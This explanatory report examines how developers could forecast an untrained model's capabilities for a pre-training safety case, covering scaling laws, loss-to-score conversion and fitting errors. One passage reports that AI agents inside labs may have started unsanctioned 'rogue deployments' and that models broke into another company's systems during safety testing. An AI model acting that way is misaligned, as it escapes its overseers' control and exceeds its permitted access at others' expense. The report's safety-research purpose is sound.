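# Forecasting an AI model's capabilities before training as evidence in a safety case

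## What does a safety case for an untrained model have to show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries write them so that a regulator or company board can decide whether something may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024, researchers and some AI companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models trained so far.

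Most work on AI safety cases concerns models that already exist. A developer that wants to train a model more capable than any that exists may have to argue, before training starts, that the model will be unable to do certain dangerous things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the developer has to argue from a forecast. How strongly the forecast supports the argument depends on how the developer made it and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

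### Safety cases and inability arguments

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition for AI, which splits a safety case into four parts. The objective is the standard of safety the developer must meet. In the paper's illustration, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are the reasons to think the system meets this standard, and the evidence, such as test results, supports those reasons. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer must persuade them otherwise. Good test results alone are therefore not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they are enough.

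*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a model is safe into four kinds, which it illustrates with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the robber is in jail (control), that the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), that the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference), or that the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability). In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even with every restriction removed.

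Clymer and colleagues also set out how to build one for an existing model. A red team, a group whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Testing these directly would be reckless, so the team designs safer "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. One of their examples is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. A model that fails when simply asked may succeed after some practice, so the developer trains it a little further on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks and checks that it still fails.

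The developer then has to support three claims: the extra training brought out everything the model could do, the red team is about as inventive as real attackers, and the model will stay incapable while people use and modify it. None of these is easy to establish, so Clymer and colleagues also want a margin of safety. A developer could provide one by showing that the model fails at much easier versions of the tasks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since written a template for this kind of argument about cyberattacks.

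Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to need other arguments, because models that keep improving will eventually cross the capability threshold. This is the level of a dangerous capability above which an inability argument no longer holds. Models may already have crossed it for some dangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. An inability argument for a new frontier model is now realistic only for dangers where its predecessors still fall well short of the threshold.

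### Why review a model before training it

This literature has mainly been about deployment. Buhl and colleagues take it as their primary example and mention the decision to begin a training run as another possible use. Clymer and colleagues note that one could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues think the emphasis on deployment is a mistake. They point out that an aerospace engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test planes not crashing is only part of the argument.

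There are also reasons particular to AI, several of which METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, lists in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it inside the company, and the model may act on goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training. METR adds that training is much harder to reverse than deployment. A company can withdraw a model to end public misuse, but stopping a training run does not prevent the theft of what it has already produced.

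When METR published this list, it was mostly reasoning in advance of evidence, but there is now some. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would have been hard to stop. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during safety testing in July 2026.

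A developer can test a model during training, which reduces how much a forecast has to show. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that a frontier run can take several months and that companies commonly save checkpoints, intermediate versions of the model that they can examine while training continues. A reviewer could let a run begin on a fairly weak argument if the developer promised to test often and to stop when the results looked bad.

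But the developer has to decide how well to guard the model, and how to isolate it during testing, before the first checkpoint exists. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, would base the safety and security measures during training on the capabilities that the developer projects, with a buffer in case the model turns out somewhat stronger than expected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws a comparison with rocket launches and certain high-risk biology experiments, for which regulators already want assurance in advance. In a survey of 51 experts that *Frontier AI Regulation* cites, 94% agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before training, and 98% agreed that they should do so before deployment.

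Feakins and colleagues worry instead that a separate "pretraining safety case" splits up one connected process. That seems right if the developer never updates the document. The concern is weaker if the case made before training is a first draft, and the developer replaces its predictions with measurements as checkpoints become available. Buhl and colleagues describe good practice in much the same way.

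### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text (often images and audio too) and has it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

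Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses. The hypothetical model in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a trillion adjustable numbers, called weights, and takes 10²⁶ operations to train. The recipe is everything else the developer chooses: the design of the network, the mixture of data, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the schedule it follows.

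To see how pretraining is going, developers measure the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that they kept out of the training data. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that really came next at position i, then over N tokens

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69. A lower loss is better, but a reviewer cannot tell from the loss whether a model can write working malware. Developers test for abilities like that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

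Pretraining produces a "base model" that has learned a lot but does not yet follow instructions well. Post-training covers everything that comes afterwards. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct proof or code that runs. Developers then often add scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, keep notes and use tools such as a web browser. Many recent models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, which takes more computing power per use.

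These later stages matter a good deal for forecasting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. Before then, they came largely from pretraining bigger models with more data and compute.

### What changes when there is no model to test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can interact with an existing model, but have to infer a future model's capabilities from models that exist now.

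Ordinary safety cases also involve some forecasting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, allows for a year of better prompting and scaffolding after release. But the developer adds that allowance to a measurement of the model, and before training there is no such measurement. For an inability argument, the red team can still list its attack strategies and write the proxy tasks, but it can't run the tasks or do the extra training that should bring out hidden ability. Instead of reporting that the model failed the tasks, the developer has to predict that it will fail them, however hard anyone tries to make it succeed.

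*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) outlined an early approach in which the developer studies weaker models, both from previous training runs and from experiments leading up to the new one, tries to forecast the results of the planned run, and uses the forecast in a risk assessment. If the outlook is bad, the developer can delay the run, change the training method or train a smaller model. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer commit to concrete predictions, such as benchmark scores at various checkpoints, so that reviewers can see early on whether the forecast is going wrong.

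Outsiders can also do some checking before the run. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Belfield suggests that developers disclose the planned compute, the length of the run, a description of the data and the capability they expect. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, imply that these figures should be consistent with one another. Outsiders could question a developer that announced a huge run but expected a modest model. If the figures are consistent, Belfield argues, outsiders can have more confidence that they are accurate, though capabilities can't be predicted perfectly.

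In a cruder approach, the developer tests its current model for "precursor" abilities, milder skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If it finds none, it assumes that a somewhat larger model will also be safe. Barnett and Thiergart find this assumption, often called a safety buffer, in the safety policies of several leading companies, and they consider it poorly supported. The gap between the milder skill and the dangerous one may be smaller than the developer thinks, or both may appear together. A safety buffer is still a forecast, but it includes no numerical estimate of how much more capable the next model will be.

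### From compute to a capability threshold

Spelled out, the forecast has four links.

1. From the planned compute and recipe, the developer predicts the loss at the end of pretraining.
2. From the loss, it predicts scores on tests.
3. It estimates how much post-training, scaffolding and other tools will raise those scores.
4. It compares the raised scores with a capability threshold and argues that a model scoring below the threshold could not do the dangerous thing.

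Some links are weaker than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, treats overall loss as predictable before training but warns that sudden transitions break extrapolation for individual capabilities. For the third link, the developer has to guess at techniques that may not exist yet. The fourth compares two uncertain quantities, because the threshold is also an estimate of how a test score relates to real-world harm.

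The errors in each step of a forecast add to its total error. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a mistake in the predicted loss typically shifts the final score by 3 points, the step from loss to score is typically off by another 4, and the guess about post-training is typically off by 12. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total is the square root of 3² + 4² + 12², which is 13 points. If they share a cause, they need not cancel. For example, a better training method than the developer planned for might both lower the loss and make post-training work better. If all three errors always moved together, the typical total would be 19 points. If the forecast is 15 points below the threshold and errors follow a bell curve, the finished model would land above the threshold about one time in eight with independent errors, and more than one time in five with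 errors that always move together.

An inability argument needs an upper bound on the model's capabilities, so the direction of a forecast's error matters as much as its size. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the developer predicts 45. If the true score is 20, the forecast is far off but the argument still holds, whereas a true score of 62 defeats it. Overprediction isn't dangerous, but it wastes the developer's money on unneeded precautions. *Certified Safe* relies on this cost, together with the threat of a paused run or closer scrutiny after an underprediction, to keep developers accurate. But ordinary accuracy is not quite what a reviewer wants, because a method whose errors fall evenly on both sides of the true score predicts too low about half the time.

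There is also reason to expect forecasts to err in the dangerous direction, by underestimating what a model will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a test gives only a lower bound on ability, since a model may fail because the testers did not find the right approach. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Forecasters fit their curves to results like that first 5%, so if testers underestimated the earlier models, the prediction for the next one will be too low as well.

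## How accurately can a run's loss be predicted?

Developers can study the step from compute and recipe to loss more cheaply than the other three links. They train a series of small models, called proxy runs, with the recipe they plan to use for the large one, then fit a scaling law to the losses and extend it to the planned amount of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that such laws are observed regularities and are not guaranteed to hold at untested amounts of compute or data.

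### The formulas

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. The simplest relates the loss L to training compute C alone:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant estimated from training runs. This is a power law, which means that a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage from any starting point. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys laws of this kind and finds exponents near 0.05 in almost every study. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

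With enough compute, this law would give a loss of almost zero, and the model would be nearly certain of every next token and always right. Text isn't that predictable. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a formula with a floor in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow, so each further reduction in loss of the same size takes more compute than the last.

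Researchers estimate the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) from real training runs. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. A computer starts with a guess at the constants and compares the loss the formula gives for each run with the measured loss. It then adjusts the constants to shrink the differences until it can't improve further. The team used a measure of error that gives less weight to large misses than squaring them would, so that a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so the standard procedure starts it from 4,500 different guesses and keeps the best result.

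With the constants in hand, a forecaster only has to put in the N and D of the planned run.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models that it had trained by the same method. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the floor. None of the smaller models had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without looking at any of its partial results, and measured the loss on internal company code that it had kept out of the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows it on a chart.

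That is a very long extrapolation. A developer planning a run ten times larger than its last one could normally do proxy runs much closer to the target. But a reviewer can't derive an error margin from "high accuracy", and GPT-4 was a single run. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that it remains unclear which techniques and conditions made such an accurate extrapolation possible.

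According to the report, a large focus of OpenAI's project was also building training methods that behave predictably at different scales, since a run of that size leaves little room for tuning along the way. The result therefore shows what a well-prepared developer can achieve. Another company would need to show that its own training methods are as predictable before citing the result as evidence for its own forecast.

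### Two forecasts from the same runs

The Hoffmann formula shows how much can depend on the fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat one of Hoffmann's three analyses. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They then fitted the same formula by the same method and got different constants:

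- Hoffmann and colleagues: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849
- Besiroglu and colleagues: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test its conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, its size term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of about 1.974.

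Suppose the developer uses ten times the compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the developer could multiply each by the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term falls to 0.055 and the data term to 0.049, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.921. Hoffmann's constants give lower losses for both runs.

| Constants | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times the compute | Predicted improvement |
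|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, rounded as printed in the paper | 1.937 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 1.921 | 1.854 | 0.067 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.974 | 1.921 | 0.053 |

For the larger run, the refit predicts a loss 0.067 higher than the unrounded Hoffmann forecast. Hoffmann's constants predict that ten times the compute would lower the loss by the same amount, so they give the smaller run the loss that the refit gives the larger one. Two teams could therefore fit the same formula to the same experiments and disagree by a factor of ten about the compute needed to reach a given loss.

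A developer that had already trained the smaller model could remove most of this disagreement. It would know that model's true loss and would need the formula only to predict the improvement, on which the two sets of constants differ by just 0.014. This is a good reason to forecast from the largest finished run with the same recipe, if there is one, rather than from the formula alone.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. First, Hoffmann's paper printed its constants with too few digits. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The second, more serious mistake was in the software, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The averaged values were so small that the search stopped before finding the best constants. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

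The early stop also made the paper's confidence intervals too narrow. α and β determine how quickly model size should increase with compute, and Hoffmann's team reported that the exponent for this increase lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval was about 50 times wider. Hoffmann's team had estimated its uncertainty in a standard way, by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the constants varied. Because the search stopped early every time, the constants hardly varied.

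That error is the more worrying of the two for a safety case, because a reviewer who received the original paper as evidence would have seen a forecast with a tiny margin of error and had no obvious reason to doubt it. The interval was also for one exponent, whereas a reviewer needs a prediction interval for the next run's loss. The mistake happened to be on the safe side, because Hoffmann's constants gave too low a loss and so too strong a model, but a search that stops early could also have erred in the other direction.

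### How many curves fit the data

Better software does not remove the problem entirely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show that very different constants can fit the same small runs almost equally well. They fitted the Hoffmann formula in the usual way to four sets of real training runs, including those Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the most and least optimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

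Part of that spread arises because the usual search method did not find the best possible fit for any of the four datasets. But in an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit yet differed by a factor of 75.

The factors are so large because the curve is nearly flat near its floor. With the refitted constants above, tenfold compute lowers the loss by only 0.053, so a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. A 1% error in loss corresponds to a twofold error in compute for the 70-billion-parameter model and about a threefold error for the larger one. A 1% error is a good curve-fitting result, but a reviewer should convert it to compute before deciding that it's small.

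Mlodozeniec and Frei also give an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the predictions of every curve that fits about as well as the best one. It divides the possible constants into regions and rules out those that can't contain a good fit, continuing until it can guarantee the limits. A developer could report this range instead of a single number. The range would account for the ambiguity in the fit, but it assumes that the formula has the right shape.

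The formula's shape also affects accuracy. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas on a large collection of training runs by fitting each one to the runs that used less compute and predicting the 112 that used the most. A new formula that combines elements of the Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas had an average error of 0.60%. The ordinary Hoffmann formula's error was 3.9 times as large. It was highest, at about 3.5%, on runs with a near-optimal balance of model size and data, which are the runs a developer would usually be planning.

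### Tests on larger runs

Delphi, a set of 88 training runs that share one recipe, is a good test of how accurate forecasts are when the forecaster knows the recipe and does the work well. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted several methods to the 81 smaller runs and compared how well they predicted the loss of the seven larger ones, the biggest of which used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The plain Hoffmann formula was off by 0.149 on average, and the Delphi team's own earlier forecast was off by 0.018. The method that *Meta Models* proposes, which uses a machine-learning system to correct the formula's errors, was off by 0.009.

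The error grew with distance from the data, which the average doesn't show. For the corrected formula, it was 0.005 and 0.006 on the six runs closer to the data, and 0.032 on the largest run. That last figure comes from just one run and might have been bad luck, but that run most resembles the situation in a safety case.

Scaling laws can also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models trained on particle-physics data and used it to predict the loss of five larger runs, at up to 113 times the compute. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

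These results justify some confidence. With a fixed recipe and careful fitting, a forecaster can extrapolate a hundredfold or more and often land within about 1% of the true loss. But researchers who publish a scaling law have usually found that it works, so published results probably overstate the method's accuracy. These averages also don't show the direction of the errors, and for an inability argument the dangerous error is a final loss below the forecast. A developer submitting a backtest, a check of its method on past models, should therefore report the direction of each error as well as its size.

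### What happens when the recipe changes

All of those tests kept the recipe fixed. Frontier developers don't, and a better recipe moves the whole curve.

Kaplan's team concluded from its scaling laws that a developer with more compute should use most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model would become about 5.4 times larger under its rule, and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at the same rate, by a factor of about 3.2 each. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later researchers attributed the disagreement to rather mundane details, such as which parameters Kaplan's team had counted and how it had tuned its training runs. The paper also confirmed the Hoffmann team's finding.

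*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's was equivalent to multiplying compute by between 1.75 and 4, with larger gains for larger models. Someone who forecast a 2022 model from proxy runs that used Kaplan's balance could have fitted the curve perfectly and still underestimated the model, because those runs contained no information about a better way to use the same compute.

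Recipes have improved in many other ways. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data was equivalent to 12 times the compute, and newer designs to 3.7 times. The two gains were nearly independent, so multiplying them gives a 2025 recipe equivalent to using about 44 times as much compute with the 2019 recipe. At that rate, effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) would have nearly doubled every year even with no increase in training compute. Patel and Han caution that better data may help large models less than it helped their small ones. They also measured progress with easy benchmarks instead of loss, because loss on one fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data.

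Extrapolating within a recipe is easy to confuse with extrapolating over calendar time. A developer extrapolates within a recipe when it fits a curve to proxy runs and predicts the loss of a larger run of the same kind. An outside observer usually has only a list of released models, and extrapolates over calendar time by plotting their losses against their dates. The slope of the observer's line depends on how fast the developer added compute, how much its recipe improved and when it chose to release a model. That slope can change abruptly even if the scaling law for each recipe is exactly right.

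### OpenAI's loss series

Companies normally keep the pretraining loss of their models secret, but in November 2026 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed it for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures partly because he wants AI companies to agree on safety standards that use loss as a common measure.

OpenAI tested the 13 models in the series on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. These figures can't be compared with the losses of around 1.9 in the worked example, because code is a different kind of text.

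Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the series for METR. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line by nine months in February would have predicted a fall of under 0.02, but at the new rate the loss fell by nearly 0.12. The forecast would have erred in the dangerous direction, underestimating the improvement by 0.10, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

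The factor of seven is uncertain. METR has since given a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

OpenAI may still have predicted every one of these losses quite well, since it knew how much compute it was about to use and could train small models with the new recipe, but outsiders cannot check. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Such a chart would help readers begin to separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better recipes.

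gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had been unable to use before. The timing fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

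A comparison with Anthropic gives this account some support. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was rather flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A company catching up after a long stall would produce that pattern. But the two companies used different test data, so one can compare only the shapes of their curves.

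The next forecast depends on which explanation is right, and thirteen data points are too few to tell. If OpenAI was mostly releasing a backlog, the steep line should flatten once the backlog is gone. But Pachocki thinks that another burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, and that AI itself will contribute to the discoveries (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). In that case, the recent slope might be a better guide than the old one, or might even underestimate progress.

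The break may also be less sharp than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so if each token covers more text, each is harder to predict and the loss rises, even if the model is just as good. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024. An uncorrected switch could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper, but it couldn't have caused the fall, which began two years after the switch.

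The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. One of his worries is that recent models have trained on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this on 19 models whose weights are public. Their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other data were strongly correlated, and Ivanov concludes that the choice of text doesn't matter much. But OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that the makers of those models did not. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

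If loss reflects ability, benchmark results should also have started to improve faster in early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, nor METR's own index shows such a change. Techkoll reports a tentative explanation from three METR researchers. They suggest that models differ in how well they use the text they write while working through a problem, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. OpenAI's earlier models would have improved mainly in their use of written reasoning and its recent ones mainly in pretraining, so scores rose steadily throughout. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits this explanation, since it places GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together in loss although they are almost three years apart.

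## Does a predicted loss give a predicted test score?

The mismatch between OpenAI's losses and its benchmark results suggests that a developer needs a second forecast to convert a predicted loss into a predicted test score. Some of these forecasts have been impressively accurate, but others have missed by ten points or more, sometimes with the same method on the same test.

### The two-step method

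The loss that developers track during pretraining is an average over many kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any particular test. Forecasters therefore often use a "task loss", which depends only on how much probability the model gives to the test's correct answers. They first predict the planned run's task loss with a scaling law, just as they would predict ordinary loss. They then use an S-shaped curve to convert this prediction into a percentage of correct answers.

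The curve has this shape because scores have a floor and a ceiling. A weak model guesses, so its score stays at chance level even while its loss improves. The score then climbs quickly and levels off once the model gets nearly everything right.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published the constants of the curves they fitted. One is for HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options:

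accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73 / (1 + e^(−12.74 (L − 0.77)))

L is the task loss, in bits per byte of text (a different unit from the losses in the previous section). Suppose a forecaster predicts a value for L, and the true value is 0.05 lower.

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 0.05 lower | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 27.1% | 28.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 73.7% | 11.2 |
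| 0.55 | 94.8% | 96.7% | 1.9 |

The same error in predicted loss changes the predicted test score by 11 points in the middle of the curve but hardly at all at either end. A reviewer should therefore ask where on the curve a forecast falls before deciding how accurate the loss forecast needs to be. The small effect at the bottom of the curve is less reassuring than it looks, because a forecaster whose small models all score near chance has almost no data on where scores start to rise.

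### Forecasts for Llama 3 and OLMo 2

The best-known tests of this method date from 2024 and concern models that are now far behind the frontier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's forecast of how its flagship model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. The small runs used at most 10²² operations each, and the flagship used 3.8 × 10²⁵, at least 3,800 times as many. Meta shows the result on a chart and reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

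That is a long extrapolation, but it is one test of one model, and the prediction was slightly too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety case. Meta also fitted its S-curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs and so covered a higher part of the curve. A developer with a recent predecessor model could do the same.

Bhagia's team tried the method on eight tests. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two larger models trained on the same data mixture, the 7 billion and 13 billion parameter models in the openly published OLMo 2 family. The whole ladder used about 1% of the compute of the two targets. The smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder,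 and the larger target used about 200 times as much.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fitted scaling law predicts a HellaSwag loss of about 0.65, which the curve above converts to a score of about 86%. The forecast was off by 1.2 points. Across all eight tests, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were within 0.6 points on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and within about 2 on HellaSwag and two other tests of common sense, PIQA and Social IQa. They were off by 3 to 5 points on two more tests.

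The method did badly on science questions. It missed by 8 and 10 points on ARC-Easy, and by 10 and 11 on ARC-Challenge, which Meta had forecast accurately. On both tests the predicted loss was too high and the predicted score too low, so the largest errors also underestimated capability, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety case.

Bhagia and colleagues then used the same ladder to predict the test scores of a 32-billion-parameter model, which took nearly 600 times the compute of the ladder's largest run. The errors grew overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

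These results depend on a scoring method that suits small models. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. In the more familiar format, the model is given lettered options and has to answer with a letter, and models do no better than chance at this until they reach several billion parameters. The team could still forecast MMLU scores in the lettered format to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of one large run and the first quarter of the other, which is too late to help decide whether to start the run.

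### The effect of wrong answers

A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.10, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, as a scaling law might predict, but the small model answers correctly and the larger one doesn't. Even a perfect forecast of the task loss wouldn't reveal this, because that loss depends only on the probability of the right answer.

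In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictability is lost when a model's probabilities are turned into a test score. They took five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the models' results correlated with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the right answer. The share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to add up to one across the available answers, which makes the result depend on the wrong answers' probabilities too. Marking each answer simply right or wrong reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

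Schaeffer's team found that switching to a smoother score, the Brier score, didn't restore the lost predictability, as some researchers had hoped a smoother score would. The Brier score grades the model's probabilities instead of its final choice.

Another remedy is to forecast a loss that includes the wrong answers. When Bhagia and colleagues tried this, the second step became somewhat more accurate on average, but the overall forecasts got worse. The new loss differed so little between a model that guesses and a good one that tiny errors in the first step became large errors in the second. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% correct. The forecast errors on MMLU rose from under 1 point to 9 and 10 points.

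### Single tests and averages

Random variation on individual questions partly cancels out over a test with thousands of questions, and averaging over many tests helps further. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models on three datasets. They predicted the error rate (the share of wrong answers) of the largest models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, from models that used a twentieth of the compute. Averaged over 17 tests, the predicted error rate was within 3% of the true one for every dataset, and within 0.05% in the best case. On HellaSwag alone, the forecasts were off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate.

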